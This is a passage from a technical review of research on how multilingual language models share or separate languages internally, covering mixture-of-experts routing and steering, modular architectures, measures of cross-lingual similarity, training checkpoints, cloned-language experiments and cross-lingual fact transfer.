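Without the early experts, the model often misread the problem, and accuracy in Swahili fell from 54.8% to 6.8%. Without the late ones, it often solved the problem but failed to answer in the right language. French accuracy rose slightly, from 86.4% to 88.0%, while the score for answering in French fell from 88.0 to 3.6. This resembles the effect of removing language-specific neurons from ordinary models, but it more cleanly separates working out an answer from writing it in the right language.

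The small effect in the middle layers is weaker evidence that those layers are language-neutral, because they contain few exclusive experts and so the intervention removed little there.

### Steering towards the experts used for English

If the middle layers hold shared skills, a model might do better in Swahili when its router selects the experts it would use for the same task in English. Bandarkar and colleagues looked for these experts by measuring the share of tokens on which each expert was active in English maths problems and subtracting its share in general English text. They did the same for medicine and for each language.

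No expert in any of the four models had a difference above 0.3 for both a task and a language other than English. Bandarkar and colleagues take this as evidence that the models separate language from reasoning. However, few experts pass this threshold for any task or language, so the lack of overlap may be due to chance. The test would also miss experts with a weaker role in both.

They then raised the scores of the maths or medicine experts in the middle layers:

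z_k ← z_k + λ · s(z)

Here z_k is the router's score for expert k, s(z) is the standard deviation of all the scores, and λ was usually 0.5. In some cases, they instead forced the router to choose the expert for every token. These are the average results in languages other than English:

| Model | Maths, before and after | Medicine, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 76.4%, 78.0% | 68.2%, 69.1% |
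| Phi-3.5-MoE | 57.5%, 58.9% | 57.8%, 58.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 68.9%, 71.5% | 63.8%, 64.5% |

The researchers had identified these experts entirely from English text, so the gains suggest that the experts help with the same task in other languages. English maths scores fell slightly in all three models, so the gains probably don't come from a general boost to mathematical ability. GPT-OSS made the largest gain, from 52.4% to 62.0% in Swahili, but Qwen3 lost 4.4 points in Thai. Steering layers just outside the middle region made performance worse. Bandarkar and colleagues tuned the settings separately for each model and task, so some of these small gains may come from choosing settings that happened to work.

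Chen and colleagues steered Qwen3 towards shared experts in proportion to how strongly each was associated with English or Chinese. Average maths accuracy in six other languages rose from 80.8% to 82.7% with English and to 81.5% with Chinese. They conclude that steering works best between related languages, but their results only partly support this. German gained nothing from English and 0.8 points from Chinese, and the largest gain from English was in Swahili, which is unrelated to it. One question in 125 is worth 0.8 points, so most differences between languages amount to one or two questions.

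### Assigning modules to languages in advance

Researchers had earlier tried to lift the curse of multilinguality by assigning modules to languages by hand. *Lifting the Curse of Multilinguality by Pre-training Modular Transformers* (Pfeiffer, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) introduced X-MOD, a model that fills in hidden words, as XLM-R does. All languages share its attention and feed-forward layers, but each language also has its own small module in every layer. The comparison model had the same design, except that all languages shared a single module in each layer.

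Both designs were trained on 13, 30, 60 and 75 languages. The fully shared model got worse as languages were added, even when it was trained on the same amount of text in each of the original 13. X-MOD performed as well or better as languages were added. With 60 languages, X-MOD's average score for recognising names was 62.8, against 58.8 for the shared model. For judging whether one sentence follows from another, X-MOD scored 73.5 and the shared model 72.5.

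X-MOD still relied heavily on sharing. Pfeiffer and colleagues trained it on each task in English, adjusting only the shared layers, then swapped the English module for another language's, such as Swahili. The model could then do the task in Swahili, so the shared layers must have learned it in a form that works with other languages' modules. Adding a language required only a new module and new token vectors, and on the sentence task the model performed as well in added languages as in those present from the start. Adding modules to an ordinary multilingual model after training did not remove the curse of multilinguality.

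It isn't clear whether separation itself or extra capacity produced the gains. X-MOD and the shared model it was compared with use the same amount of computation per token, but X-MOD stores about 690 million parameters for 60 languages (270 million in the shared layers and 7 million in each module), while the shared model stores 277 million. In experiments with learned routers, extra experts also reduced the performance lost when languages were added, even though no one assigned the experts to languages. With only 13 languages and a short training run, the shared model performed slightly better than X-MOD.

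In *Breaking the Curse of Multilinguality with Cross-lingual Expert Language Models* (2024), Blevins, Limisiewicz and colleagues made copies of a multilingual model with 1.7 billion parameters and trained each copy separately on different languages. They called the resulting set of models X-ELM. Eight copies trained on two languages each had an average perplexity of 12.19 across the 16 languages, compared with 12.97 for a single copy trained on all the same text.

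The sixteen single-language copies had higher perplexity than the eight bilingual ones in every language except Swahili, which had been paired with Vietnamese, a distant language. Some single-language copies also did worse than the single model trained on all 16 languages. A well-chosen second language evidently helped more than it interfered, even though it took up half of the copy's training.

X-ELM made it easy to add a language without damaging the others. Blevins and colleagues copied the Turkish expert and trained it on Turkish and Azerbaijani, which gave a perplexity of 32.7 in Azerbaijani. Training one model on all the new languages and their partners gave 65.7. But predicting text better barely improved performance on tasks. On a story-completion test without examples, the bilingual experts scored 57.79%, and the multilingual model they started from scored 57.76%. Eight experts also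 take eight times the storage of one. Since every expert started from the same multilingual model, the experiment can't show what languages would lose if they had never shared any training.

More recent designs impose less separation. Zheng and colleagues (2025) built a medical model for 50 languages with experts for language families. Khandelwal and colleagues adapted a version of OLMoE they had trained further to six new languages by training a few experts in the last two layers. Training only the experts tied to a related language averaged 78.7% on a grammar test. Also training five widely shared experts per layer raised the average to 83.6%, while training more language-specific experts instead gave 77.7%. Retraining the whole model scored about 90% but required roughly a hundred times as much computation.

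### What routing can and cannot show

The same expert can perform different computations for different languages. OLMoE's router reduces a hidden state of 2,048 numbers to 64 scores, so at least 1,984 independent directions in the hidden state have no effect on which experts it selects. French and Chinese states could differ along those directions and still go to the same experts, which could process them differently.

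Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, prove a bound on how much the routing scores of two hidden states can differ. Similar states must get similar scores, though dissimilar states may too, and tests on five models confirmed this. Shared routing in the middle layers therefore results largely from similar hidden states and adds little independent evidence of shared computation.

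Researchers disagree about whether an expert is a sensible unit to study. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) argues that an expert can be treated as one interpretable module, because its neurons respond to fewer unrelated things than those of ordinary models. *RouterInterp* (2026), by contrast, finds that the features that best predict when an expert is used cover many unrelated topics.

Neurons inside the experts can differ between kinds of text in ways that routing doesn't show. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) scored each neuron by the size of its contribution to the layer's output, including the router's weight. They selected the top 6.25% for several kinds of text, including Chinese, mathematics and code. Two samples of the same kind shared 58 to 74% of these neurons, while samples of different kinds shared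 15 to 24%. The overlap within a kind was far greater than the choice of experts alone would predict. Because these texts differed in content as well as language, the experiment doesn't show that a model uses different neurons for the same problem in French and Chinese. Comparing translations could test that.

Training rules also affect how specialised the experts appear. Most developers add a penalty that stops the router from sending everything to a few experts:

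penalty = N · Σ f_i · P_i

N is the number of experts, f_i is the share of tokens that go to expert i, and P_i is the average probability the router gives it. Suppose a layer has four experts, uses one per token, and has a separate expert for each of four languages. If the model computes the penalty on a batch of French text, the router sends every token to the French expert with probability 1, and the penalty is 4 × 1 × 1 = 4. Spreading the French tokens evenly across the experts would reduce it to 1. If the batch contains equal amounts of all four languages, the penalty is already 1, so it doesn't discourage a French expert.

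In *Demons in the Detail*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that experts hardly specialised when the load was balanced within small batches, which often contain only one kind of text. Balancing over much larger, mixed batches produced clear specialists, including experts used heavily for several kinds of Chinese text. A model may therefore lack language experts because of its balancing rule, even if its languages have little in common internally.

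This is less of a concern for Qwen3, the model with the clearest division between layers. According to *Seeing but Not Thinking* (2026), Qwen3's developers balanced the load over large batches, which allowed the router to specialise. The router specialised by language in the early and late layers, so the balancing rule is unlikely to be the main reason languages share experts in the middle layers.

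## Measuring how much is shared, and when sharing appears in training

Much of the evidence that languages share a model's middle layers comes from similarity between hidden states, which researchers measure in several ways. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) applied four of these measures to the same 21 models, with 125 million to 14 billion parameters. The measures often gave conflicting results, in one case about whether a family of models shared much between languages at all.

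### Four measures of sharing

Holmström and colleagues gave each model the same 1,012 sentences in each of ten languages. Suppose X is a table of one layer's hidden states for the English sentences, with one row per sentence, and Y is the matching table for French. The first two measures compare X and Y after subtracting each column's average.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures overall geometric similarity. It is high if sentences that lie close together in English also lie close together in French:

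CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖ )

The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. Rotating one language's hidden states does not change the score, so two languages could score 1 while using completely different directions in the model's space.

Average neuron-wise correlation (ANC) does not allow such rotations. For each of the d numbers in a hidden state, it correlates the values on the English sentences with the values on their French translations, ignores the sign and averages the results:

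ANC = (1/d) Σ |corr(X_j, Y_j)|

GMM dominance, named after Gaussian mixture models, works on single tokens. It first reduces the hidden states to the directions along which they vary most, keeping 98% of the variance. It then models each language's tokens as a cloud, much like the geometric probe in the section on English, and counts how often a token fits another language's cloud better than its own.

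Interlingual local overlap (ILO) looks at nearest neighbours in the full hidden state. For each token, it finds the five others with the most similar hidden states. The "bridge" score for French is the share of French tokens whose five neighbours include at least three other languages. The "reach" score is the share of the nine other languages that turn up among the neighbours of any French token. ILO combines them:

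ILO = 2 · bridge · reach / (bridge + reach)

If 30% of French tokens qualify as bridges and all nine languages appear, the score is 0.6/1.3, or about 0.46. Neighbours don't have to share a meaning, so clusters of full stops from different languages would also raise the score.

### Hidden states in a narrow cone

Hidden states tend to lie in a narrow cone instead of pointing in all directions, a property called anisotropy. Suppose two unrelated sentences have the hidden states (1, 0) and (−1, 0). They point in opposite directions, so their cosine similarity is −1. If the model adds (0, 10) to every hidden state, they become (1, 10) and (−1, 10), and their similarity rises to 99/101, or about 0.98, even though the sentences have no more in common than before.

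At the layers where sharing peaked, random pairs of hidden states in Holmström and colleagues' models had an average cosine similarity of 0.86 to 0.99. Leino and Tiedemann (2026), in *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*, found the same problem in models they trained on English and Finnish. The similarity of translations rose sharply between layers 4 and 6, but so did that of random English-Finnish sentence pairs. Translations scored higher than random pairs even in an untrained model, perhaps because translations share names.

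Subtracting the average hidden state removes a common shift like (0, 10), but hidden states can also be anisotropic because they vary far more along some directions than others. They might differ by hundreds along two directions and by about one along all the others. Those two directions would then account for nearly all the variance, and a method that keeps 98% of the variance could discard whatever distinguishes French from Spanish.

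In every model with a high GMM dominance score, the method kept just two directions at the peak layer, out of 1,024 to 5,120. Holmström and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise the language at such layers. The classifiers did no better than chance with the two directions that GMM dominance uses, but reached 96 to 99% accuracy with the ones it discards. If the kept directions contain no information about which of ten languages a token belongs to, the token should fit another language's cloud better about 90% of the time, which matches Qwen3-8B's score of 0.90. A high score therefore shows that the largest directions are language-neutral, but gives little information about the rest of the hidden state.

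### The XGLM models and cross-lingual transfer

The clearest disagreement concerns XGLM, a family of models trained on 30 languages. GMM dominance puts it level with OPT, whose training text was almost all English:

| Model | GMM dominance | ILO | CKA | ANC | Transfer score | Directions needed for 98% of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 3,477 |
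| XGLM-4.5B | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 1,702 |
| BLOOM-560M | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 20 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 2 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 2 |

The transfer score measures how well a model performs a task in other languages after learning it in English. Holmström and colleagues trained each model on English examples of five tasks, such as reading comprehension and topic classification, and averaged its results in up to nine other languages. XGLM-4.5B did much better than OPT-6.7B and nearly as well as BLOOM-7.1B, so it evidently shares a good deal across languages. Its hidden states vary along well over a thousand directions, and GMM dominance misses sharing spread across so many.

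CKA hardly distinguished the models, with all 21 scoring between 0.58 and 0.73. Holmström and colleagues attribute this to the common direction of the cone, but the CKA formula subtracts averages, which should remove a common shift. A more likely reason is that CKA gives more weight to directions with more variance, so a few high-variance directions can dominate the score.

ILO was the best predictor of transfer, with a rank correlation of 0.90. A correlation of 1 would mean that ranking the models by ILO and by transfer gives the same order.

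| Measure | Correlation with transfer | After allowing for model size | Tasks with a significant correlation | Holds within model families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILO | 0.90 | 0.84 | 5 of 5 | Yes |
| ANC | 0.84 | 0.84 | 5 of 5 | No |
| GMM dominance | 0.52 | 0.50 | 2 of 5 | No |
| CKA | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0 of 5 | No |

The last column shows the hardest test. Model families differ in training data and architecture, so a measure could correlate with transfer only because both vary between families such as Qwen and OPT. To rule this out, Holmström and colleagues shuffled the transfer scores among models of the same family 10,000 times. Only 1.4% of the shuffles produced a correlation as high as the real one for ILO, compared with about 40% for ANC. ILO's correlation also remained at 0.78 without the OPT models, and subtracting the average hidden state changed no model's ILO by more than 0.01.

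Shared word fragments don't seem to explain the result either. Within 20 of the 21 models, languages with higher ILO tended to have better transfer, and controlling for each language's vocabulary overlap with English made little difference.

XGLM is a problem for ILO too, because ILO and transfer were essentially unrelated within this family. The largest model, XGLM-7.5B, had the lowest ILO of the five (0.24) but the best average transfer. Training it on the English tasks raised its ILO by 0.18 to 0.29, depending on the task, whereas the ILO of most models barely changed. The original model may have had a capacity for sharing that its hidden states didn't yet show. The correlation of 0.90 is a good reason to prefer ILO to the other three measures, but it comes from only five families, all tested on well-resourced languages, and Holmström and colleagues don't call ILO a validated measure of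 sharing.

### From separate to shared neurons and features

Developers sometimes release checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. In BLOOM-1.1B, Holmström and colleagues found that GMM dominance rose from 0.13 at step 10,000 to 0.79 at step 100,000, and that ILO rose over the same period. They describe this as an abrupt phase transition, but they had no checkpoint between those two steps, so the rise could also have been steady.

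SmolLM3, a model from Hugging Face, already scored 0.81 at its first available checkpoint, so any jump came earlier. Late training on reasoning then widened the band of high-scoring layers from 22 to 30. BLOOM-560M's score did not jump during its original training. Later training to follow instructions raised the score from 0.21 to 0.84, but raised the model's ILO only from 0.25 to 0.37.

Riemenschneider and Frank found growing overlap between languages in BLOOM-560M. They looked for neurons whose activity distinguishes sentences containing a concept, such as "earthquake", from other sentences in the same language. At step 1,000, the neurons for a given concept were rather different from one language to another. By step 400,000, two languages shared on average about a sixth of the 500 neurons that best distinguished a concept in each, far more than expected by chance. The overlap grew mainly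 in layers 10 to 17 of 24.

They then took the neurons identified from Spanish sentences about earthquakes, fixed them at their typical values for that concept, and had the model generate text without a prompt. At training step 10,000 the model wrote mostly in Spanish, but at step 400,000 it wrote about earthquakes in English. A growing tendency to write in English may partly explain the switch, but by then the neurons could evidently make the model write about the topic without making it write in Spanish. Neurons identified from Swahili text never made the model write in Swahili.

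To follow individual features through training, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, used a crosscoder. This is a sparse autoencoder that builds one list of features for several checkpoints at once:

f = ReLU( Σ_c W_c h_c + b )

Here h_c is the hidden state that checkpoint c produces for a token, W_c is that checkpoint's matrix, and f holds the activities of the shared features. Each checkpoint also has its own matrix for rebuilding its hidden state from f. Researchers can therefore estimate how much removing the same feature would change each checkpoint's preference for the correct verb form.

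Bayazit and colleagues compared BLOOM-1B after 6, 55 and 341 billion tokens of training. At the first checkpoint, the model had features specific to one language, such as one for main verbs in English. Some features already worked across languages, including one for relative pronouns ("who", "que") that mattered about equally at all three checkpoints. Others became important later. For a feature for proper names in six languages, 5% of the total effect came from the first checkpoint and 64% from the last.

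For each language, Bayazit and colleagues listed the ten features that mattered most for matching verbs to subjects in number. English, French, Spanish and Portuguese shared slightly fewer of these at 55 billion training tokens than at 6 billion, then considerably more at 341 billion. Accuracy was about the same at the last two checkpoints, so the model kept reorganising its features after accuracy levelled off.

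Arabic and Hindi remained more separate. Most of the features that Hindi shared with other languages responded to punctuation or brackets. Hindi verbs can agree with the object instead of the subject, depending on the verb's aspect, so it makes sense for the model to process them differently. The analysis covers only one middle layer, and a list of ten features can change noticeably when one or two drop out.

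### Translation that starts as copying

Körner and colleagues tested whether a model can use a shared concept to produce a word, which neuron overlap doesn't show. They repeated their concept patching on 26 checkpoints of EuroLLM-1.7B. For most language pairs, patching in the averaged concepts worked about as well as ordinary translation throughout training. Concepts taken from English alone had similar effects, so there was little sign that the model first built separate concepts for each language and merged them later.

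Translation improved again in the last 10% of training, especially for Polish, Russian, Finnish and Estonian. The averaged concepts also produced the exact expected word more often. By then, the developers had begun using text aligned across many languages, instead of mostly pairing each language with English. But they had also raised the share of high-quality text from 9% to 34%, which could explain the improvement just as well.

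EuroLLM was trained on 4 trillion tokens, and much of the sharing was in place by its first checkpoints. To see how sharing begins, Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026), in *Copy First, Translate Later*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on nine languages. They saved 200 checkpoints, one every 185 million tokens, and tested each on single-word translation.

At first, the model copied words from the examples in the prompt, then increasingly the word it was supposed to translate. Between 7 and 15 billion training tokens, copying accounted for up to 56% of its answers. Copying gives the right answer when two languages spell a word the same way, but it can also cause errors. Asked for the French equivalent of German "irrtümlich" ("mistaken"), the model copied the first token, "irr", and completed it as "irréparable".

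Grammar developed alongside copying. By 9.5 billion training tokens, the model preferred the correct verb form in more than 90% of cases in each of the six European languages tested. It did not begin to translate words that share no tokens with their translations until about 11 billion, so it had learned a fair amount of each language's grammar before it could translate such words.

The researchers combined the middle layers (10 to 15) from an earlier checkpoint with the first and last layers of the final model. The combined model reached 90% of the final model's accuracy with middle layers from 18.8 billion tokens, about halfway through training, and 98% with those from 25 billion. The middle layers were evidently almost ready while the rest of the model was still learning to use them, so they developed faster than the model's answers suggest.

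The early layers seem to have been the main obstacle. Replacing them with their final versions improved translation in every combination tested, while replacing only the middle layers did not. Part of the attention mechanism in the first three layers also strongly influenced copying. Doubling its parameters nearly tripled copying in the final model, and halving them reduced copying with little harm to translation.

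The final model translated only 32% of the words correctly and was still improving when training ended. These results describe how sharing begins in a model of this size, but may not predict how it develops over trillions of tokens.

### Whether models need parallel text

Developers often add parallel text (sentences paired with their translations) in the hope of helping a model connect its languages. Leino and Tiedemann tested this by training four 1.4-billion-parameter models that were similar except for their share of parallel text, which was 0, 1, 2 or 5% of the training data. Each model trained on 200 billion tokens, 80% English and 20% Finnish.

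Because cosine similarity was unreliable, they also used a correlation measure that ignores linear differences between the two languages' hidden states. Scores for translated sentence pairs peaked at about 0.7 in all four models, well above those for mismatched sentences or an untrained model. In the most language-neutral layers, the activations of close to 60% of neurons barely differed between English and Finnish, again regardless of the amount of parallel text.

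Parallel text may have helped early in training. Leino and Tiedemann took models trained with different amounts of parallel text and added a vector that made them continue English stories in Finnish. During the first 20,000 of about 95,000 training steps, the model with the most parallel text wrote the most coherent continuations relative to its normal Finnish, and the model with none wrote the least coherent. This advantage later faded.

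The experiment shows that explicitly pairing translations was unnecessary, at least at the proportions tested, but it does not show that equivalent content in both languages was unnecessary. To keep the subject matter similar, Leino and Tiedemann drew 5% of every model's text from the same collections of translations. The model without parallel text may therefore have been trained on many of the same sentences in both languages, just not side by side. Web text can also contain translations that filters miss.

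In all four models, the number of language-specific neurons fell quickly at the start of training, then rose until the end. By then, about 4,700 of the 132,000 neurons in the model without parallel text were good at identifying Finnish, compared with about 4,500 in each of the others. Alignment between the languages persisted despite this rise.

The two results are compatible because the most language-specific neurons were mainly in the first and last few layers, while the languages were best aligned in the middle layers. A model can get better at recognising and writing Finnish without separating the concepts it shares with English, so counting language-specific neurons is a poor way to measure how much a model shares. The increase in these neurons also doesn't contradict Riemenschneider and Frank's finding that neurons become more shared, since they counted neurons that respond to a concept,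 while Leino and Tiedemann counted neurons that identify a language.

### Gradual or abrupt

Holmström and colleagues report sudden transitions, while Riemenschneider and Frank describe a gradual convergence. Much of this disagreement seems to come from the measures used. GMM dominance keeps only enough directions to reach 98% of the variance. If the combined share of the two largest directions rises steadily from 97% to 98.1%, the method drops all the others once that share reaches 98%, and the score can jump even though the model has changed very little.

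At its peak layer, BLOOM-560M needs 20 directions to explain 98% of the variance but only two to explain 90%, the same number as the larger BLOOM models. Its failure to make the jump may therefore depend partly on the threshold. ILO, which has no variance threshold, rises more gradually in Holmström and colleagues' more detailed results, although they describe the two measures as jumping together. BLOOM-560M's ILO score is intermediate, which fits the overlapping neurons that Riemenschneider and Frank found in that model.

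The features in BLOOM-1B support the same conclusion. Judging by the token counts, Bayazit and colleagues' checkpoints at 6 and 55 billion tokens correspond roughly to steps 10,000 and 100,000, between which GMM dominance rose sharply. Over that interval, the number of important agreement features that the European languages shared fell slightly. The large change in the geometry of the hidden states therefore did not make these languages rely on more of the same features for agreement.

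A third answer comes from CKA and ANC, which were already substantial in the middle layers of the earliest BLOOM checkpoints. Translations share names, numbers and length, which could make their hidden states correlate before the model has learned much about meaning.

Some abilities appear fairly quickly. In *Copy First, Translate Later*, translation without shared tokens started at around 11 billion training tokens, and the middle layers improved steeply soon afterwards. Leino and Tiedemann saw alignment begin to rise within 5,000 steps, or about 10 billion training tokens, in models of similar size. In both cases, the improvement then continued over many checkpoints. The studies with the most frequent checkpoints therefore support an early start followed by long refinement.

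### Does a lack of capacity force languages together?

Riemenschneider and Frank interpret the convergence as compression, in which a model short of capacity merges its separate encodings. They support this with mutual information, which measures how well the neurons for a concept in one language predict those in another. Mutual information rose during training along with the overlap. This shows that the encodings became more redundant across languages, as compression would require, but any other cause of sharing would also make them more redundant.

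Holmström and colleagues' results add to the evidence in the introduction that smaller models do not share more across languages than larger ones. ILO rose with model size, from 0.25 to 0.40 in BLOOM and from 0.35 to 0.66 in Qwen3. The largest XGLM model was the only exception.

A better version of the hypothesis would compare a model's capacity with the amount it has to learn. Qwen3-0.6B is about the same size as BLOOM-560M but was trained on roughly a hundred times as much text, and its ILO is higher (0.35 compared with 0.25). The extra text could have left it with less capacity relative to what it had to learn, or could have given it more time to learn connections between languages. The two models also differ in architecture and data. Within the Qwen3 family, where the amount of text is similar, the larger models still share more.

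The timing is also hard to reconcile with the idea that a model merges languages only once it runs out of capacity. In *Copy First, Translate Later*, the middle layers were almost ready after the model had read about 11 tokens per parameter, while it was still improving at both grammar and translation. Nobody measured how much of its capacity was in use, so some layers may still have run short. The number of language-specific neurons in Leino and Tiedemann's models also kept growing, which would be surprising if those models were short of capacity.

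## What makes training merge two languages or keep them apart

Limited capacity does not seem to be enough to make a model merge its languages, so something else about training must matter. This is hard to identify in ordinary models because natural languages differ in many ways at once. English and Arabic, for example, differ in script, grammar, subject matter and amount of text. Researchers have therefore built artificial languages in which they can control each difference separately.

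### Two copies of English

Cloned languages are two copies of one language that differ only in their token numbers. Suppose a vocabulary has 16,000 tokens and "flower" is number 500. In the second copy "flower" becomes number 16,500, and every other token's number also goes up by 16,000. The copies have the same words, grammar and subject matter, but the model receives only the numbers, and no number occurs in both copies. Each number starts with its own random vector, called its embedding. The model can learn that 500 and 16,500 mean the same thing only from the similar contexts in which they occur.

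If a model can't transfer anything between clones, it has little hope with real languages that share no tokens. Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation*, tested this on small models trained on 1.2 billion tokens of English books. They measured the benefit as token efficiency:

efficiency = (tokens a single-language model needs to reach the same perplexity) / (tokens the bilingual model read in that language)

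A value above 1 means that text in the other clone helped.

| Training text | Perplexity, clone 1 | Perplexity, clone 2 | Efficiency, clone 1 | Efficiency, clone 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One copy of English, all the text | 21.9 | – | 1 | – |
| One copy, half the text | 25.3 | – | 1 | – |
| One copy, a tenth of the text | 48.4 | – | 1 | – |
| Two clones, split 50/50 | 26.1 | 26.1 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
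| Two clones, split 90/10 | 22.5 | 32.8 | 1.00 | 2.08 |

With an even split, the bilingual model did worse in each clone than a model trained on just half the text, even though both clones were the same language. With a 90/10 split, each token of the rarer clone was worth about two tokens of single-language training. The embeddings of matching tokens also became more alike, with an average cosine similarity of up to 0.28 instead of 0.02. For the same text in the two clones, the similarity of the gradients (the parameter changes that training would make in response to a text) rose from 0.07 to 0.53, so learning from one clone now also helped with the other.

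More clones also led to more sharing. With ten clones in equal shares, efficiency was about 1.7. When one clone made up half the text, efficiency in the other nine reached about 3.6. *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* reports a similar result for eight clones. A 42-million-parameter model needed five times as much training as a single-language model to reach the same loss. Without sharing, it would have needed eight times as much, since each clone supplied an eighth of the text, so the efficiency was 8/5, or 1.6. These results fit the idea that a crowded model has to compress, though a clone with little text of its own also has more to gain from the others.

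The advantage of a dominant language is much less certain for real languages. Schäfer and colleagues repeated the experiment with English and French, and the rarer language again did better than it would have alone. With French at 10% of the text, its efficiency was 1.05 with separate vocabularies and 1.27 when the languages shared the tokens they have in common. But hidden states and gradients were no more alike than with an even split, and longer training pushed the efficiency below 1, whereas it had increased the benefit in the clones. Schäfer and colleagues call the evidence for real languages inconclusive. French may have gained simply because almost any help benefits a language with little text.

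### A common solution that training does not find

The failure between evenly split clones is an extreme case of compartmentalization, in which a model can't use in one language what it learned in another. The model has the capacity for a better solution. *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* found that clones did not increase the loss when matching tokens started with identical embeddings, even though the embeddings were free to change during training. A model trained on one copy of English also recovered within 2% of the original number of steps when its embeddings were duplicated and training continued on several clones.

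Showing the model which texts match was less effective. The researchers turned part of the training text into translation exercises, each a passage in one clone followed by the same passage in another. Small models learned to translate almost perfectly, but their loss on ordinary text hardly improved unless there were eight clones, or six when training strongly discouraged large parameters. In a model with about a billion parameters and eight clones, the penalty fell only when translation exercises made up half of the text. A model can evidently learn to translate between two languages and still keep separate procedures for each.

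### When the language is a useful clue

Training might keep languages apart because a text's language can help predict its content. Spanish texts mention Madrid more often than German texts do, so a model that has not yet learned where anyone was born can guess birthplaces better by using the language. Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* that this early shortcut can shape how the model stores facts. They expect this to happen when the language both predicts the content and is easy to detect.

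One study tested this on models with about 2 million parameters, trained on invented facts about the cities and years in which people were born and died. Each "language" was a set of sentence patterns made of random tokens. Names, cities and years were the same in both, as if the model read "Alice Brown was born in Berlin" and "Alice Brown nació en Berlin". Some facts appeared in both languages and others in only one. The models had to complete each single-language fact in the other language. They recalled facts in the original language more than 99% of the time, but their accuracy in the other language ranged from 40 to 100%.

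Blum and colleagues varied how well the language predicted the content by adding the same set of new facts to the training data in two ways. In the balanced version, every city and year occurred equally often in both languages. In the imbalanced version, each new fact went into the language that already mentioned its city or year more often. Transfer was consistently worst in the imbalanced version. Balancing helped even when no fact appeared in both languages.

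Blum and colleagues changed the tokenizer to vary how easily the model could detect the language. A model with one token per word can identify the language from a single word of the pattern, while a model with one token per letter has to read several letters first. Models with letter tokens transferred facts best, but changing the tokenizer changes other things too. The researchers therefore kept the letter tokens and wrote one language in capitals, which made it easy to detect again, and transfer got worse.

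Blum and colleagues compared the hidden states just before the answer in two models. The training data included 30% of the facts in both languages for one model and 8% for the other. Around checkpoint 564, early in runs that can last tens of thousands of steps, the 8% model's hidden states were more alike for different facts in the same language than for the same fact in different languages. That model never transferred facts well between languages, while the 30% model eventually did so perfectly.

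They turned this comparison into a unification score:

U = average over facts of sim(X, Y) / sim(X, X)

Here X and Y are the hidden states of a fact's statements in the two languages, and sim is average cosine similarity. If statements of a fact have a similarity of 0.9 within a language, the score is 0.5 when their similarity across languages is 0.45 and about 0.94 when it is 0.85. Across training runs, the score correlated with transfer at 0.97, and a gradient-based version at 0.94.

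The correlation is high enough that the score can help predict transfer without test questions in the other language. The correlation is weaker evidence that separate hidden states cause transfer to fail, because the share of facts that appeared in both languages also correlated strongly with transfer, and Blum and colleagues changed the training data rather than the hidden states directly. Their experiments that balanced the content or disguised the language give better causal evidence, but about the effect of the data.

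### Measuring how far a fact travels

Nobody knows how often a given fact appears in each language in ordinary training text. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, solved this problem by inventing 2,048 facts, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. They had a language model write hundreds of short texts about each fact, including news items, advertisements and forum replies, and mixed these into the training data. In each language, a fact appeared either not at all or about 20, 100 or 1,000 times, and the full set of facts covered every combination of these counts across the two languages. They then tested the trained model on the facts with multiple-choice questions in both languages.

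They fitted a straight-line formula to the results:

accuracy in A = α + β_A · N_A + β_B · N_B

N_A and N_B are the numbers of times the model read the fact in languages A and B, and the β values are the gains in accuracy per reading. The equivalence score is 100 · β_B/β_A. It gives the value of a reading in the other language as a percentage of the value of a reading in the language of the question. Here is an example with made-up numbers:

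| Readings in English | Readings in Arabic | Correct answers in English |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30% |
| 100 | 0 | 50% |
| 0 | 100 | 35% |
| 100 | 100 | 55% |

A hundred readings in English add 20 points, so β_A is 0.2 points per reading. A hundred readings in Arabic add 5 points, so β_B is 0.05. The score is 100 × 0.05/0.2, or 25%. The model would have to read a fact four times in Arabic to gain as much as it does from one reading in English. The scores below are averages over both directions.

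| Languages | 360 million parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| English and Arabic | 0.9% | 5.9% |
| English and Russian | 1.9% | – |
| Two clones of English | −2.6% | −1.5% |
| Two clones, trained on identical text | −0.1% | – |

In the smaller English-Arabic model, training on a fact a thousand times in English raised accuracy on English questions by about 49 points, while training on it a thousand times in Arabic raised that accuracy by about 0.3 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The negative scores for the clones, two copies of English with different token numbers, are also noise around zero. Two copies of English therefore share facts no better than English and Arabic do, and different token numbers are enough to keep the facts separate.

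These clones are a problem for a simple reading of Blum and colleagues' account. When both clones have identical text, apart from the small number of invented facts, knowing the language doesn't help predict the content, yet no facts transferred between them. The results probably differ because names had the same tokens in both of Blum and colleagues' languages, so "Alice Brown" could lead to the same stored fact in either language. Names have different tokens in the two clones, as they do in English and Arabic. Balanced content may help a model that already has a link between its languages, but not create that link.

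### How much has to be shared

Gaber and colleagues tested how much overlap the clones need by tying together part of the embeddings of matching tokens. Each embedding in their smaller model has 960 numbers. With 20% tying, matching tokens share 192 of these throughout training, and the rest can differ.

| Share of each embedding tied | Equivalence score |
|---|---|
| 0% | −2.6% |
| 20% | 8.6% |
| 50% | 82.7% |
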